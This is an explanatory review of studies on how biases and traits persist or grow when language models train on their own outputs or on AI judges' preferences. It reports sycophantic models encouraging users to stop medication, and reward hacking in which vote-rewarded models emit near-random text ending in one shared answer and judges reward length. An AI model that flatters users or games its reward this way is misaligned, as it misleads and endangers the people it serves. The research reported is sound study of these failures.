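Copying can preserve or amplify a bias, depending on how a model turns its probabilities into outputs. Taori and Hashimoto (2023), in *Data Feedback Loops*, give the example of photographs of female health workers that don't show whether each woman is a doctor or a nurse. In the training data, two thirds of the photographs are labelled "nurse". A model that always picks the most likely label will assign "nurse" to every new photograph. If its labels double the size of the dataset, the share labelled "nurse" rises from 67 to 83 percent. A model that samples labels in proportion to its probabilities will assign "nurse" to a random two thirds of the new photographs, so the share stays at 67 percent. The sampling model is less accurate, with 56 percent of its labels correct against 67 percent for the other model.

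Taori and Hashimoto call a training method *uniformly faithful*, with error $\delta$, if the average bias of a model's outputs is always within $\delta$ of the bias in its training data. Suppose that between one model and the next, the dataset gains $m$ examples labelled by people and $k$ labelled by the latest model. They prove that the model's bias then never differs from that of the original human data by more than

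$$\frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta$$

Let $B$ be the largest excess bias that any model in the loop reaches. The human examples have no excess, so the excess in the training data is at most $\frac{k}{m+k}B$. A model can exceed its training data by at most $\delta$, so $B \le \delta + \frac{k}{m+k}B$, which rearranges to the bound $B \le \frac{m+k}{m}\delta$. If models supply half of the new labels, the excess bias is at most $2\delta$, and if they supply four fifths, it is at most $5\delta$.

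This limit disappears when $m$ is zero. If each model learns only from its predecessor's output, the errors can add up to as much as $t\delta$ after $t$ generations. Over ten generations, an error of 0.1 percentage points per generation allows a drift of one point, and an error of 5 points allows a drift of 50. The argument therefore holds for a pure copying loop only if the copies are very accurate or their errors tend to cancel out.

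In Taori and Hashimoto's experiments, bias grew slightly in one dataset and much more in another. When half of the photographs in a dataset showed dogs and models supplied 80 percent of the new labels, the share of predicted dogs rose by only 0.8 percentage points over about 90 rounds. Another dataset showed people doing things such as cooking. For activities in which 70 percent of the people were women, the first model already predicted "woman" 90 percent of the time, and that share reached 97 percent within 16 rounds. For activities in which most of the people were men, the share of "man" predictions rose.

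They also fine-tuned GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to complete sentences from the web. One version used *nucleus sampling*, which draws each word at random from the most likely candidates, here those that together hold 90 percent of the probability. Another used *beam search*, which extends several partial texts at once and outputs the most likely result it finds. The average number of quotation marks, a sign of repetitive text, rose from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search but only from 0.4 to 0.6 with nucleus sampling. The share of toxic completions fell to 11.5 percent with beam search and stayed at 14.5 percent with nucleus sampling, although 23 percent of the human text was toxic. Favouring likely text can therefore strengthen one bias while weakening another.

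*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026), a position paper, rejects the idea that models mirror their training data, because studies typically find biases exaggerated in the models' output. But finished assistants have usually also gone through preference training and often run with settings that favour likely words, so an exaggerated bias in their output doesn't show that imitation caused the exaggeration.

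### Planted traits over several generations

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested copying directly in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further.) They planted seven traits in language models: mystical bliss, superstitious faith in luck, hopelessness, sycophancy, cynicism about human nature, pessimism about shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, and misalignment, for which the examples were risky financial advice.

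For each trait, Roe and colleagues fine-tuned an original model on a small set of examples to get a *planted model*. The planted model answered open-ended requests for advice about work, health and everyday life. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on those answers, had it answer more requests, and repeated the process. Because every generation started from the original weights, a trait could pass from one generation to the next only through the text. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored the answers to 12 test questions for the strength of the trait, from 1 to 100, and separately for coherence. Roe and colleagues counted a run as amplification if any generation from the fourth onwards scored at least 15 points above the planted model.

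Most traits held steady or faded, but faith in luck grew when the model given that trait had learned from 24 examples and each later generation from 30 or 40 answers. With 26 examples instead of 24, it faded almost to nothing by the sixth generation. Larger samples made copying steadier but did not make traits grow. When each generation learned from 250 or 1,000 answers, the bliss trait stayed roughly constant, and in some runs it lasted for 20 generations.

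They also trained models on free-form documents to imitate how model-written web pages enter pretraining. These runs covered bliss, misalignment and pessimism about Nvidia in four models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Only 12 of 270 runs met the threshold. In a 32-billion-parameter model, bliss and misalignment grew when each generation learned from 30 documents, but not when it learned from 50. A separate test on a smaller model kept the weights from one generation to the next and found no significant growth.

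To test whether the growth was due to chance, the researchers reran some of the chat experiments in which a trait had grown. They kept the same planted model and settings but changed the random seeds, the numbers that determine which answers the model samples and how training unfolds. Faith in luck grew again in 0 of 10 reruns of one experiment, and sycophancy in 5 of 10 reruns of another. Across all traits, the trait grew again in 43 of 170 reruns. When the researchers also retrained the planted model with a new random seed, the trait grew again in only 1 of 170.

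That last figure understates how often traits grow. Some traits were planted with so close to the minimum number of examples that retraining often failed to plant them at all, leaving nothing to grow. For hopelessness, the planted model barely showed the trait with 14 examples but showed it clearly with 16. When the original planted model was used, hopelessness grew again in 20 of 30 reruns, which is too often to dismiss as chance. Copying can evidently amplify some traits from some starting points, at least with samples this small.

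The 15-point rule can also miss growth. A trait that gained 2 points per generation for six generations would not count, and neither would a trait that started above 85, because the scale ends at 100. But a single unusually high score is enough to qualify a run. The results are much stronger evidence against frequent large jumps than against slow growth.

Roe and colleagues acknowledge that they used small datasets, single-turn prompts, few test questions and only two model families, Qwen3 and Llama 3. Laboratories train on far more text. If larger samples make copies more faithful, as the bliss runs suggest, planted traits should last longer at that scale but grow less erratically. These experiments don't show whether the traits would also grow slowly.

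### Strength against coherence

When a trait did grow, the answers usually got worse. In one run, the model's belief in luck rose almost to the top of the scale, but by then it was producing little except lucky emojis and phrases such as "Ah, the golden thread!" Some models that expressed hopelessness repeated "I'm sorry" over and over. Roe and colleagues see this decline as a natural safeguard, because a developer would notice a broken model and a reader would have little use for its output.

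Sycophancy is an exception. Models that became more sycophantic fell back on stock praise, but their text still read fluently. They encouraged users who planned to max out their credit cards, stop taking medication or replace surgery with essential oils. A developer who checked only whether the text was readable might miss this. That check also can't catch a moderate increase in bias that stops before the text breaks down.

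### How repeated copying loses variety

Such broken text is one symptom of model collapse. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) notes that researchers define the term differently, and it defines collapse in terms of rising error rather than lost variety. According to *A Tale of Tails* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues, who defined the term in 2023, traced collapse to two causes. Each model learns from a finite sample, which tends to omit improbable outputs, and no model fits its training data perfectly.

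*RAG Collapse* (2026) illustrates the effect of finite samples with a die. Suppose someone rolls a fair die ten times, never gets a 2, and then reweights the die to match those rolls. The reweighted die can never land on 2, and neither can any later die reweighted to match its rolls. Ten rolls of a fair die miss at least one face 73 percent of the time.

A quantity such as answer length loses variety more gradually. Suppose that lengths follow a bell curve, and that each generation fits a new curve to $n$ answers from the previous one. The standard fit measures how far the answers lie from their own average. That average is closer to them than the true one is, so the fit slightly underestimates the variance, the usual measure of spread:

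$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma_{t+1}^2] = \frac{n-1}{n}\,\sigma_t^2$$

The next generation samples from the narrower curve and underestimates the variance again. The table shows the average remaining variance. In the last column, samples are unlimited, but each model discards the shortest and longest 5 percent of its answers.

| Generation | 10 answers | 100 answers | Unlimited answers, extremes discarded |
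|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 90% | 99% | 62% |
| 5 | 59% | 95% | 9% |
| 10 | 35% | 90% | 0.9% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 61% | under 0.001% |

Dividing by $n-1$ instead of $n$ corrects the underestimate and keeps the average variance across chains constant. Most chains still narrow, but a few widen enough to offset them.

Discarding extremes does far more damage here than using a sample of only 100. In a simulation in *ForTIFAI* (2025), variance collapsed rapidly under biased sampling even with 10,000 samples per generation. Laboratories have plenty of data, so their text-generation settings probably matter more than sample size. Their training also rarely resembles these closed loops. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes work suggesting that many catastrophic scenarios rest on unrealistic training set-ups.

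### Whether collapse and amplification are one process

Collapse can look like amplification, because random drift eventually takes any single run to one extreme or the other. Suppose 67 percent of a model's stories about nurses feature a woman, and only drift changes that share. Drift does not change the average across many runs, so the share would eventually reach 100 percent in 67 percent of runs and zero in the rest. The first group would appear to amplify the stereotype, and the second would appear to remove it. A group that appears in 3 percent of stories would vanish in 97 percent of runs. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) cites earlier findings that feedback loops particularly harm the representation of minority groups.

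If a bias grows for a reason other than chance, it should grow in the same direction in most runs. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Amplification*, used a simulation to argue that such growth is separate from model collapse. On a scale from 0 to 1, their first model had an average of 0.6 and the real data had an average of 0.5. When they fitted each new model to 10,000 samples in the ordinary way, the average stayed at 0.5 for ten generations. When they gave extra weight to data that the previous model considered likely, the average moved back towards 0.6.

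This fits the view that plain copying is neutral, because the bias returned only when something favoured what was already likely under the model. The result separates the two processes less cleanly, because the weighted models also became steadily narrower. Such narrowing is a typical symptom of collapse, though here small samples did not cause it.

### Political slant in GPT-2

Wang and colleagues then looked for the same effect in GPT-2. They fine-tuned it on 1,518 political articles, split equally among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning American outlets. The model read each article in blocks of 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) and wrote a 64-token continuation of each block. These continuations became the next training set, and the researchers repeated the process for ten generations without resetting the weights. A classifier trained on ratings of news outlets labelled each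 synthetic article as left, centre or right.

Before any fine-tuning, the classifier labelled 47 percent of GPT-2's articles as right-leaning and only about 5 percent as left-leaning. Fine-tuning on the balanced articles raised the right-leaning share to 54.5 percent when the model always wrote the most likely next word. After the second generation, the share grew markedly with all three text-generation methods tested, including nucleus sampling.

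In one example, the original article discussed why Donald Trump would find it hard to retreat on immigration. By the fourth generation, the model's version praised his character and called him "a man of action". By the tenth, most of the text was incoherent. The classifier was trained on real articles, so its labels are less meaningful for later generations than for early ones.

Wang and colleagues compared 66 versions of the model to see which neurons' weights changed along with its political slant or its text quality. Of 9,216 neurons, 553 tracked the slant and one tracked quality. The researchers concluded that the two problems probably have different mechanisms. But a single neuron is weak evidence for a mechanism, and the test may have been poor at detecting changes in quality.

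A better test would be to stop collapse and check whether the bias still grows. The 2024 version of *Bias Amplification* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, published 2025) reports that mixing real articles into the training data curbed both collapse and bias growth. The published version reports that the bias kept growing even when collapse was under control. That would be good evidence that collapse and bias growth are separate processes, but the change between versions is a reason for caution.

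### Gender bias in biographies

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, studied gender bias in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a half-billion-parameter model. They first trained it on 27,752 human-written biographies, spread evenly over 28 professions. In the *seeded* condition, the model then completed biographies from their first 30 tokens. In the *few-shot* condition, it wrote whole biographies after seeing three human examples. They trained each new generation of the model on this text, starting either from the same earlier model each time or from the previous generation.

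The researchers measured bias by asking the model to choose between two professions for a real person, such as nurse and physician, and comparing its accuracy for men and women. The table gives the typical accuracy gap across professions in percentage points. The control model kept training on the human biographies.

| Round | Human text | Seeded, restarted | Seeded, continual | Few-shot, restarted | Few-shot, continual |
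|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 |
| 1 | 12.6 | 17.5 | 15.8 | 16.4 | 16.4 |
| 2 | 11.3 | 17.4 | 15.4 | 16.4 | 18.8 |
| 3 | 12.4 | 14.2 | 15.9 | 18.2 | 15.6 |
| 4 | 12.6 | 18.3 | 20.4 | 19.7 | 13.9 |
| 5 | – | 17.9 | 19.4 | 18.9 | 13.5 |

The gap widened in the first round in all four synthetic conditions but not in the control, so training on the model's own text seems to have increased the bias. The evidence that the bias kept compounding is weaker. In the seeded runs that restarted each time, almost all the increase came in the first round. Two other conditions show some further growth, but the measurements are noisy and have no error ranges. In the restarted seeded runs, for instance, the gap for nurses was 27 points in the first round, 8 in the third, 49 in the fourth and 12 in the fifth.

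The last column shows that collapse can also hide a bias. By round 5, that model's score on a four-option knowledge test had fallen from 42 to 25 percent, no better than guessing. The gap for attorneys had climbed from 21 to 44 points, then dropped to almost zero, because a model that can no longer recognise attorneys makes as many mistakes about men as about women.

The measure may also exaggerate changes, because it records only the model's top choice. If the model assigns "nurse" and "physician" almost equal probability for many men, a slight shift in probability can reverse its answer for all of them, causing a large change in the reported gap even though the underlying association has hardly changed.

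### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in where the bias came from. Roe and colleagues planted traits that the original models barely showed. For hopelessness, those models scored between 2 and 5 out of 100. Each restart brought back a model without the trait, so only the text could pass it on. By contrast, GPT-2 leaned right before the experiment began and Qwen2.5 already had a gender gap of 10 points, so restarting from either model restores the bias each time.

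The theory of iterated learning predicts this pattern. A chain of learners that sample from their posterior moves towards their prior, so a planted trait should fade and a bias from pretraining should persist. The theory does not explain why a bias would grow beyond its original level, but the settings for generating text might. Proskurina and colleagues generated their seeded text at a temperature of 0.9, and any temperature below 1 makes likely words even more likely. If a model chooses "she" over "he" 67 percent of the time in a certain kind of biography, and each successor copies its predecessor's text perfectly, the share of "she" stays at 67 percent at a temperature of 1, but at 0.9 it rises to 69 percent after one generation, 77 percent after five and 88 percent after ten.

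Continual training is another possible cause. Wang and colleagues never reset the weights, and Proskurina and colleagues measured their largest gap in a continual run. But bias also rose in their restarted runs, and planted traits showed no growth in the document experiment that kept its weights. The studies differ in model, trait, sample size and measurement, so they don't show how much each of these matters. An experiment that followed a planted trait and an existing bias through the same loop, at several temperatures and with repeated runs, would be more informative than another study of either alone.

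None of these copying experiments had a judge that affected training, so they test only how bias passes through answers. When Roe and colleagues trained repeatedly on preferences with DPO, carrying the weights over each time, some traits grew reliably. Accurate copying does not protect against a judge's bias, because the successor copies a selection that the judge has already skewed.

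## The view that the loop corrects itself

Training on a judge's preferences can also improve a model if the judge tends to pick the better answer. People can often recognise a good summary that they could not have written, and language models may have the same advantage, which researchers call the *generation–verification gap*. If they do, a model can learn to write better from its own judgments. If it also becomes a better judge as it improves, each round of training starts with better labels than the last, and earlier mistakes should shrink.

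### A judge no larger than the policy

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model's preference labels can replace human ones. The researchers first fine-tuned PaLM 2 XS, a small Google model, to summarise Reddit posts. They then trained one copy on human labels and another on labels from the much larger PaLM 2 L. To label a pair of summaries, PaLM 2 L read them with the original post, reasoned about them, and gave a probability that each was better. It saw every pair in both orders, and the researchers averaged the two results. They trained a reward model on these labels and used it to train the second copy.

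Human raters preferred the AI-trained model's summaries to the baseline's 71 percent of the time, and they preferred the human-trained model's summaries to the baseline's 73 percent of the time. When they compared the two trained models directly, they preferred each half the time. In a separate test of provocative conversations, raters judged 88 percent of the AI-trained model's replies harmless, compared with 76 percent for the human-trained model and 64 percent for the baseline.

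The researchers then used PaLM 2 XS itself as the judge, so the judge was no larger than the policy. Raters still preferred the trained model's summaries 68 percent of the time. In another experiment, on helpful dialogue, the judge and the starting policy were exactly the same model. The judge scored each answer from 1 to 10 during training, without a separate reward model. Raters preferred the trained model to the starting model 66 percent of the time.

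The small judge agreed with human preferences between summaries in only 62.7 percent of cases, compared with 78 percent for the large one. But a weak preference for quality is enough to improve the policy. Suppose that half of a policy's summaries are good, and that the judge picks the good one in 62.7 percent of pairs that contain one good and one bad summary. Training on the winners then raises the share of good summaries to 56 percent in one round, by the earlier formula for compliments.

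Quality and bias therefore spread by the same arithmetic, and the judge's preferences determine which of them grows. A bias shrinks only if the judge tends to prefer answers without it. For example, if a model opens 60 percent of its answers with a compliment, and those answers win 45 percent of their comparisons with answers that don't, the share with a compliment falls to 36 percent after ten rounds.

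Lee and colleagues removed one bias themselves. When they swapped the order of two summaries, the small judge picked the same position both times in 56 percent of cases, almost always the second. Averaging the results from the two orders largely cancelled this preference, so it could not mislead the reward model. Averaging does not cancel a preference for long answers, because the longer answer is longer in either position.

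The trained policies wrote longer summaries, averaging 161 characters for the model trained on human feedback and 164 for the one trained on AI feedback, compared with 132 for the baseline. Lee and colleagues fitted a curve to the raters' choices at different length ratios to estimate how often each model would win if both summaries were equally long.

| Model compared with the baseline | Preferred | Preferred at equal length |
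|---|---|---|
| Summaries, human labels | 73% | 61% |
| Summaries, large AI judge | 71% | 59% |
| Summaries, same-size AI judge | 68% | 59% |
| Summaries, same-size AI judge scoring directly | 74% | 65% |
| Helpful dialogue, human labels | 64% | 61% |
| Helpful dialogue, large AI judge | 63% | 61% |

Length accounts for about half of the advantage in the summaries and much less of it in dialogue. The models trained on human labels show the same pattern, so AI judges are not the only source of the problem. The AI-trained model did pick up at least one odd habit, ending several of its summaries with "How do I get over this?", a question the original posts did not ask.

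This was a single round of training. It shows that a model can learn from a judge no better than itself, but not what happens when the improved model becomes the next judge. Lee and colleagues warn that AI feedback could transfer a judge's biases to the policy and amplify them.

### Three rounds of self-rewarding

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, made each new model the next judge. They trained Llama 2 70B, a pretrained model from Meta, on two small sets of examples based on human data to produce the first model, M1. One set contained 3,200 instructions with good answers written by people. The other contained 1,630 examples of how to grade an answer. A model wrote the grading explanations and scores, and the researchers kept only those whose rankings matched human rankings.

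Each round then had four steps:

1. A separate, fixed Llama model wrote new prompts.
2. The current model wrote four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model graded every answer three times out of five, and the researchers averaged the grades. It was to add a point for each of five qualities, from basic relevance to an expert, engaging answer.
4. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers became a preference pair, and the researchers trained the model on these pairs with DPO.

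Training M1 on 3,964 pairs from its own judgements produced M2, and training M2 on 6,942 pairs from its own judgements produced M3. The researchers added no new human labels after M1, but the loop was not completely closed, because they used Claude 2, an Anthropic model, to compare saved versions during training and decide when to stop.

They compared each model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo on 805 prompts, with GPT-4 choosing the winner. They also checked how often each model ranked pairs of answers in the same order as people had.

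| Model | Wins against GPT-4 Turbo | Agreement with human rankings | Average answer length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 9.94% | 78.7% | 1,092 |
| M2 | 15.38% | 80.4% | 1,552 |
| M3 | 20.44% | 81.7% | 2,552 |

The win rate doubled in two rounds, and the judge seemed to improve even though the new training pairs contained no grading examples. Yuan and colleagues suggest that a model that follows instructions better also grades better, because grading is an instruction-following task. *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs* reports a related result for separate reward models, which started with a limited number of human labels and improved by labelling extra training data for themselves.

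However, most of the judge's skill came from the human rankings. A version of the model trained only on the 3,200 answers agreed with people 65.1 percent of the time. Adding the grading examples raised this to 78.7 percent, and the two rounds of self-judging added only three more points. That small gain is modest evidence that judging improves by itself, and Yuan and colleagues expect the improvement to level off.

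### Longer answers

Answers became 42 percent longer in the first round and 64 percent longer in the second. By the definition used here, this counts as amplification if the extra length was unwanted. Some of it may have been useful, since M1 had learned from fairly short human answers. But the grading instructions called for answers that covered the question "comprehensively", and a judge can easily mistake more text for better coverage.

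The win rates can't settle this, because GPT-4 may also favour long answers. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge this, and they also compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model had written each one. They found that later models did better against a baseline, which makes it less likely that GPT-4's preferences explain the whole gain. But length can influence people's judgements too, as the adjusted results for Reddit summaries show.

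Results on tests with fixed correct answers were less favourable. Between M1 and M3, accuracy fell from 60.3 to 57.7 percent on grade-school maths problems, from 57.5 to 53.1 percent on difficult science questions, and from 35.5 to 31.9 percent on factual questions from web searches. On a broad test of academic knowledge it stayed at 69 percent. Yuan and colleagues describe the results as roughly stable and point out that their training prompts had little to do with these tests. Even so, the model's gains in GPT-4's evaluations did not carry over to questions where style earns no credit.

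A judge with a constant preference for longer answers would also make answers grow longer, because each round started from the previous model. The growth in length therefore does not show that the judge's preference changed. To test whether it did, a researcher would have to give M1, M2 and M3 the same short and long answers and compare the grades they assign. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, does report that one stylistic preference, a model's preference for its own text, grows in self-rewarding loops.

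### Fresh labels from a fixed judge

Repeating the process can correct some of a reward model's mistakes even if the AI judge never improves. When a policy starts to write answers that the reward model misjudges, a developer can have the judge label those answers and train a new reward model on them.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested this over four rounds. A model with 7 billion parameters stood in for human labellers. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the reward models had 70 or 160 million. In each round, the policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions and the large model labelled them. The researchers trained a new reward model on these labels and then trained the policy against it for 6,000 steps. They repeated nearly all the experiments with eight random seeds.

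Over-optimisation was severe in the first round. Once the policy had moved far from its starting point, the large model's score for the policy's answers collapsed to below zero. The gap between the small and large models' scores narrowed in later rounds, but most methods gained little after the third, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. The best results came from pooling the labels from all rounds and restarting the policy from the original model each round. Pooling gives the reward model more data and keeps examples of earlier policies' mistakes.

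Average scores understated the remaining problem. When Wolf and colleagues compared the whole range of scores from the two models, they found that the mismatch grew again late in every round, as the policy moved further from its starting point.

All the labels came from a large, fixed outside model, so this loop was not closed and the policy could not change the standard by which it was judged. Fresh labels brought the small reward model closer to that standard, which is an improvement only to the extent that the standard is right. If the large model favoured long answers, each round would train the small one to match that preference more closely, and this would count as progress in the experiment.

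### A proof about confidence

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, analyse a loop without any outside standard. They prove that the effect of a poor starting model shrinks exponentially over the rounds, and they describe this as a safeguard against a flawed model amplifying its own biases. Their judge doesn't grade answers against written criteria, as M1 did. An answer's score is simply the logarithm of the probability that the current model gives it:

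$$r_t(x, y) = \log \pi_t(y \mid x)$$

Each round measures its KL penalty from the latest model. Putting this score into the exact solution of the RLHF objective gives

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y \mid x)^{\,1 + 1/\tau}$$

With $\tau = 1$, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to one. If a model gives one answer 60 percent of the time and another 40 percent, the first rises to 69 percent after one round, 84 percent after two and 96 percent after three, whether or not it is correct.

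Fu and colleagues measure the quality of the starting model by

$$\kappa_0 = \mathbb{E}_{x}\!\left[\frac{1}{\pi_0(y_0^*(x) \mid x)}\right]$$

where $y_0^*(x)$ is the model's own most likely answer to prompt $x$. If that answer has a probability of 1 percent on every prompt, $\kappa_0$ is 100. A "poor" start therefore means an unsure model, not a mistaken or biased one. Their main result limits how often the model is still unsure after $T$ rounds, each with $n$ pairs of answers. If $F_T$ is the share of prompts on which its most likely answer then has a probability of at most $1-\delta$, the limit is

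$$F_T \;\lesssim\; \frac{A + B_T}{\gamma\delta\sqrt{n}}, \qquad A = c^{-1/2}, \qquad B_T = \big(1+\sqrt{nc}\big)^{-(T-1)/2}\,\sqrt{\kappa_0}$$

The symbol $\lesssim$ means that the formula leaves out constants and slowly growing factors. The proof assumes that the set of models available to training includes the ideal solution. It also assumes that the most likely answer to any prompt always has probability at least $c$ and leads the runner-up by at least a fixed margin $\gamma$ on the logarithmic scale. Only $B_T$ depends on the starting model's $\kappa_0$. With $n = 10{,}000$ and $c = 0.01$, each additional round divides $B_T$ by about 3.3.

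This achieves less than it seems to. Fu and colleagues define $c$ as the lowest confidence in any round, including the start, so $\kappa_0$ cannot exceed $1/c$. $B_T$ is therefore never larger than $A$, and even unlimited rounds can at most halve the limit. The minimum confidence is also a demanding assumption for long answers. If a model gives each of the 100 words in its most likely answer a probability of 90 percent, the whole answer has a probability of about 1 in 38,000.

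More importantly, a consistent model can still be wrong. Suppose that a model calls a nurse "she" in 60 percent of stories and "he" in 40 percent. If the score depends only on the pronoun's probability, three rounds with $\tau = 1$ raise "she" to 96 percent. This is a success under the theorem because the model has become sure of its answer, but it has also made a stereotype much stronger. The process that the proof uses to explain why a self-rewarding model becomes consistent also amplifies the model's existing biases.

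### Rewards from a model's own votes

In experiments on mathematics, a common method has a model answer the same question many times and rewards each attempt that reaches the most common answer. This works if the most common answer is usually right. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, on a single question, this reward drives the model towards its most likely answer whether or not that answer is correct.

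Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, applied the method to Alibaba's maths model Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with 32 attempts per question. At first the model improved about as fast as one trained with the correct answers. On two training sets, its best accuracy on new problems essentially matched the other model's. On a third set, with about 17,000 problems, its accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed, although its reward jumped. It was now writing almost random text followed by the same final answer to nearly every question, which earns the full reward because all the attempts agree.

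A model can fail this way even when it has worked out the right answer. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a smaller Qwen model correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer, as it also did for a question about a spinning wheel. *From the Inside Out* (2026) finds that a model's attempts come to agree much faster under vote rewards than under training with correct answers, and argues that this limits what the model learns.

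Shafayat and colleagues could avoid the collapse by stopping training early, but they needed a small set of problems with known answers to decide when to stop. Other safeguards are designed to detect the failure within the loop. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes one that intervenes when correct answers start to disappear from the votes, before a wrong answer becomes the majority. According to the survey, such methods reduce the problem, but the reward still depends on the model's own answers.

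In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026), He, Zuo and colleagues compared votes with four rewards based on a model's confidence. In nearly every setting they tried, performance rose and later fell. Even the most stable combination of settings collapsed after about 1,000 steps. They also trained a model on 25 problems, one at a time, with a confidence reward. In 22 cases, the model only became surer of its original answer, right or wrong. In the other three, two wrong answers became right and one right answer became wrong.

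Some of these rewards created stylistic biases through their scoring formulas, without anyone having a bias for or against length. One scored an answer by its total probability, which is the product of the probabilities of its words. If each word has a probability of 90 percent, a ten-word answer scores 0.35 and a twenty-word answer 0.12, so the model learned to write answers that were too short. Two others rewarded low average uncertainty per word, which the model achieved by repeating predictable words.

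Performance stayed stable for 600 steps when the model trained on 32 or 128 problems, but collapsed when it trained on 512 or more. He and colleagues suggest that a model can memorise a few answers without changing its general behaviour, whereas a large set pushes that behaviour to change. In another run, they trained the model on 32 problems for which its majority answer was nearly always wrong, and it still improved on other problems.

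A model that checks its answers can do better than one that counts votes. He and colleagues tested this with a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Finding a solution is hard, but checking one takes only simple arithmetic. The model wrote solutions and graded them itself. Its grading became less accurate after about 200 steps, as it found wrong solutions that it graded as correct, but then recovered while the true success rate kept rising. A version that had already learned to follow instructions went from just over 60 percent to more than 80 percent.

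This is good evidence that a model can correct itself when checking is much easier than solving. Whether it can also correct a bias depends on whether the judge can recognise that bias. The judge can check arithmetic against the rules of the puzzle, but it has no rule against a slightly flattering answer unless the grading criteria include one.

### Which errors cancel out

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain how a model can improve by training on wrong answers. Each training step combines the changes from a batch of questions, 256 in their main experiment, and a question's own contribution accounts for less than 1 percent of the change in the model's answer to it. If wrong votes push the model in unrelated directions, they mostly cancel out, while the correct votes share a direction and add up.

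The sizes of these effects follow from how random steps add. With 256 equal pushes in unrelated directions, the total is typically about 16 times as large as one push, because 16 is the square root of 256. With 256 pushes in the same direction, it is 256 times as large. Errors that share a direction therefore keep pace with the useful signal however large the batch becomes. Wilson and colleagues show that the size of the misdirected part, relative to the correct update, then approaches

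$$\varepsilon\,\frac{s_e}{s_g}\sqrt{\frac{\rho_e}{\rho_g}}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the share of questions with wrong labels, $s_e$ is the typical size of the errors, and $\rho_e$ measures how closely the errors align across questions. $s_g$ and $\rho_g$ are the same measures for the correct signals. If the errors don't align at all, $\rho_e$ and the limit are both zero, no matter how common the errors are.

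They tested this by comparing the direction of the update under different rewards with the direction under correct answers. A value of 1 means the two directions are the same, 0 means they are unrelated, and a negative value means they are partly opposed. The table gives results for one Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters. Values slightly above 1 come from estimation error.

| Reward | Wrong rewards | Direction |
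|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.997 |
| Correct answers, some flipped at random | 20.4% | 1.011 |
| Correct answers, some flipped according to length | 20.4% | 0.287 |
| Correct answers, more flipped according to length | 31.4% | −0.129 |
| A learned reward model | – | 0.982 |
| The model's confidence | – | 0.902 |
| The model's confidence, corrected for length | – | 0.969 |
| Length alone | – | −0.415 |

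Flipping a fifth of the rewards at random did not change the direction of the update. Flipping the same share by length, taking the reward from the longest correct answers and giving it to the shortest wrong ones, turned most of the update away from the correct direction. Correcting the confidence reward for length brought it much closer to the correct direction in this model, but worked less well in two Llama models, where the values were between 0.76 and 0.79.

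Although votes gave good directions at each step, training with them did not produce models as good as training with correct answers. After 20 steps with a larger Qwen model, the accuracy of single answers on a standard set of maths problems had risen by 23.7 percentage points with votes and 26.2 points with correct answers. The gap was larger for the majority answer from 64 attempts. It was right on 74.7 percent of problems before training, and on 77.2 percent after training with votes and 84.5 percent after training with correct answers. Wilson and colleagues measured errors over nine steps and found that they accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would. They did not study what happens over longer runs.

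Voting also requires a final answer that can match across attempts, so these results don't extend directly to essays or advice. The learned reward model in the table is closer to the judges used in RLAIF. Its value of 0.982 suggests that shared preferences can do little harm in a single update on maths problems. But a preference for length or flattery favours the same kind of answer on almost every prompt, so training on more prompts does not dilute it.

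## Does the judge share the bias of the model it grades?

A judge can correct a bias in the policy only if it tends to prefer answers without that bias. But the judge could share many of the policy's biases, because the two models often start from the same base model, or at least are trained on similar web text and with similar preference training.

### How training changes opinions and manner

The first popular assistants had a political slant. According to *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025), Hartmann and colleagues gave language models statements from voting-advice websites and found a left-libertarian, pro-environmental leaning. Early studies also found flattery. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026), Perez and colleagues reported in 2022 that larger models tended to flatter more,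 and Sharma and colleagues found flattery in several commercial assistants in 2023. Sharma and colleagues also found that answers matching a user's views were more likely to be preferred in human preference data.

The political slant persists in recent models. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) gave six models a 62-question political test scored from −2 (left) to +2 (right). All six leaned left, with averages from −1.23 to −0.42, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored between −1.10 and −1.18. The models' answers moved right when the prompt presented the user as a conservative Republican, and the models furthest to the left moved most. Part of the measured slant may therefore be sycophancy toward the presumed questioner. *PoliticsBench* (2026), which uses role-play instead of a questionnaire, found that seven of eight models leaned left.

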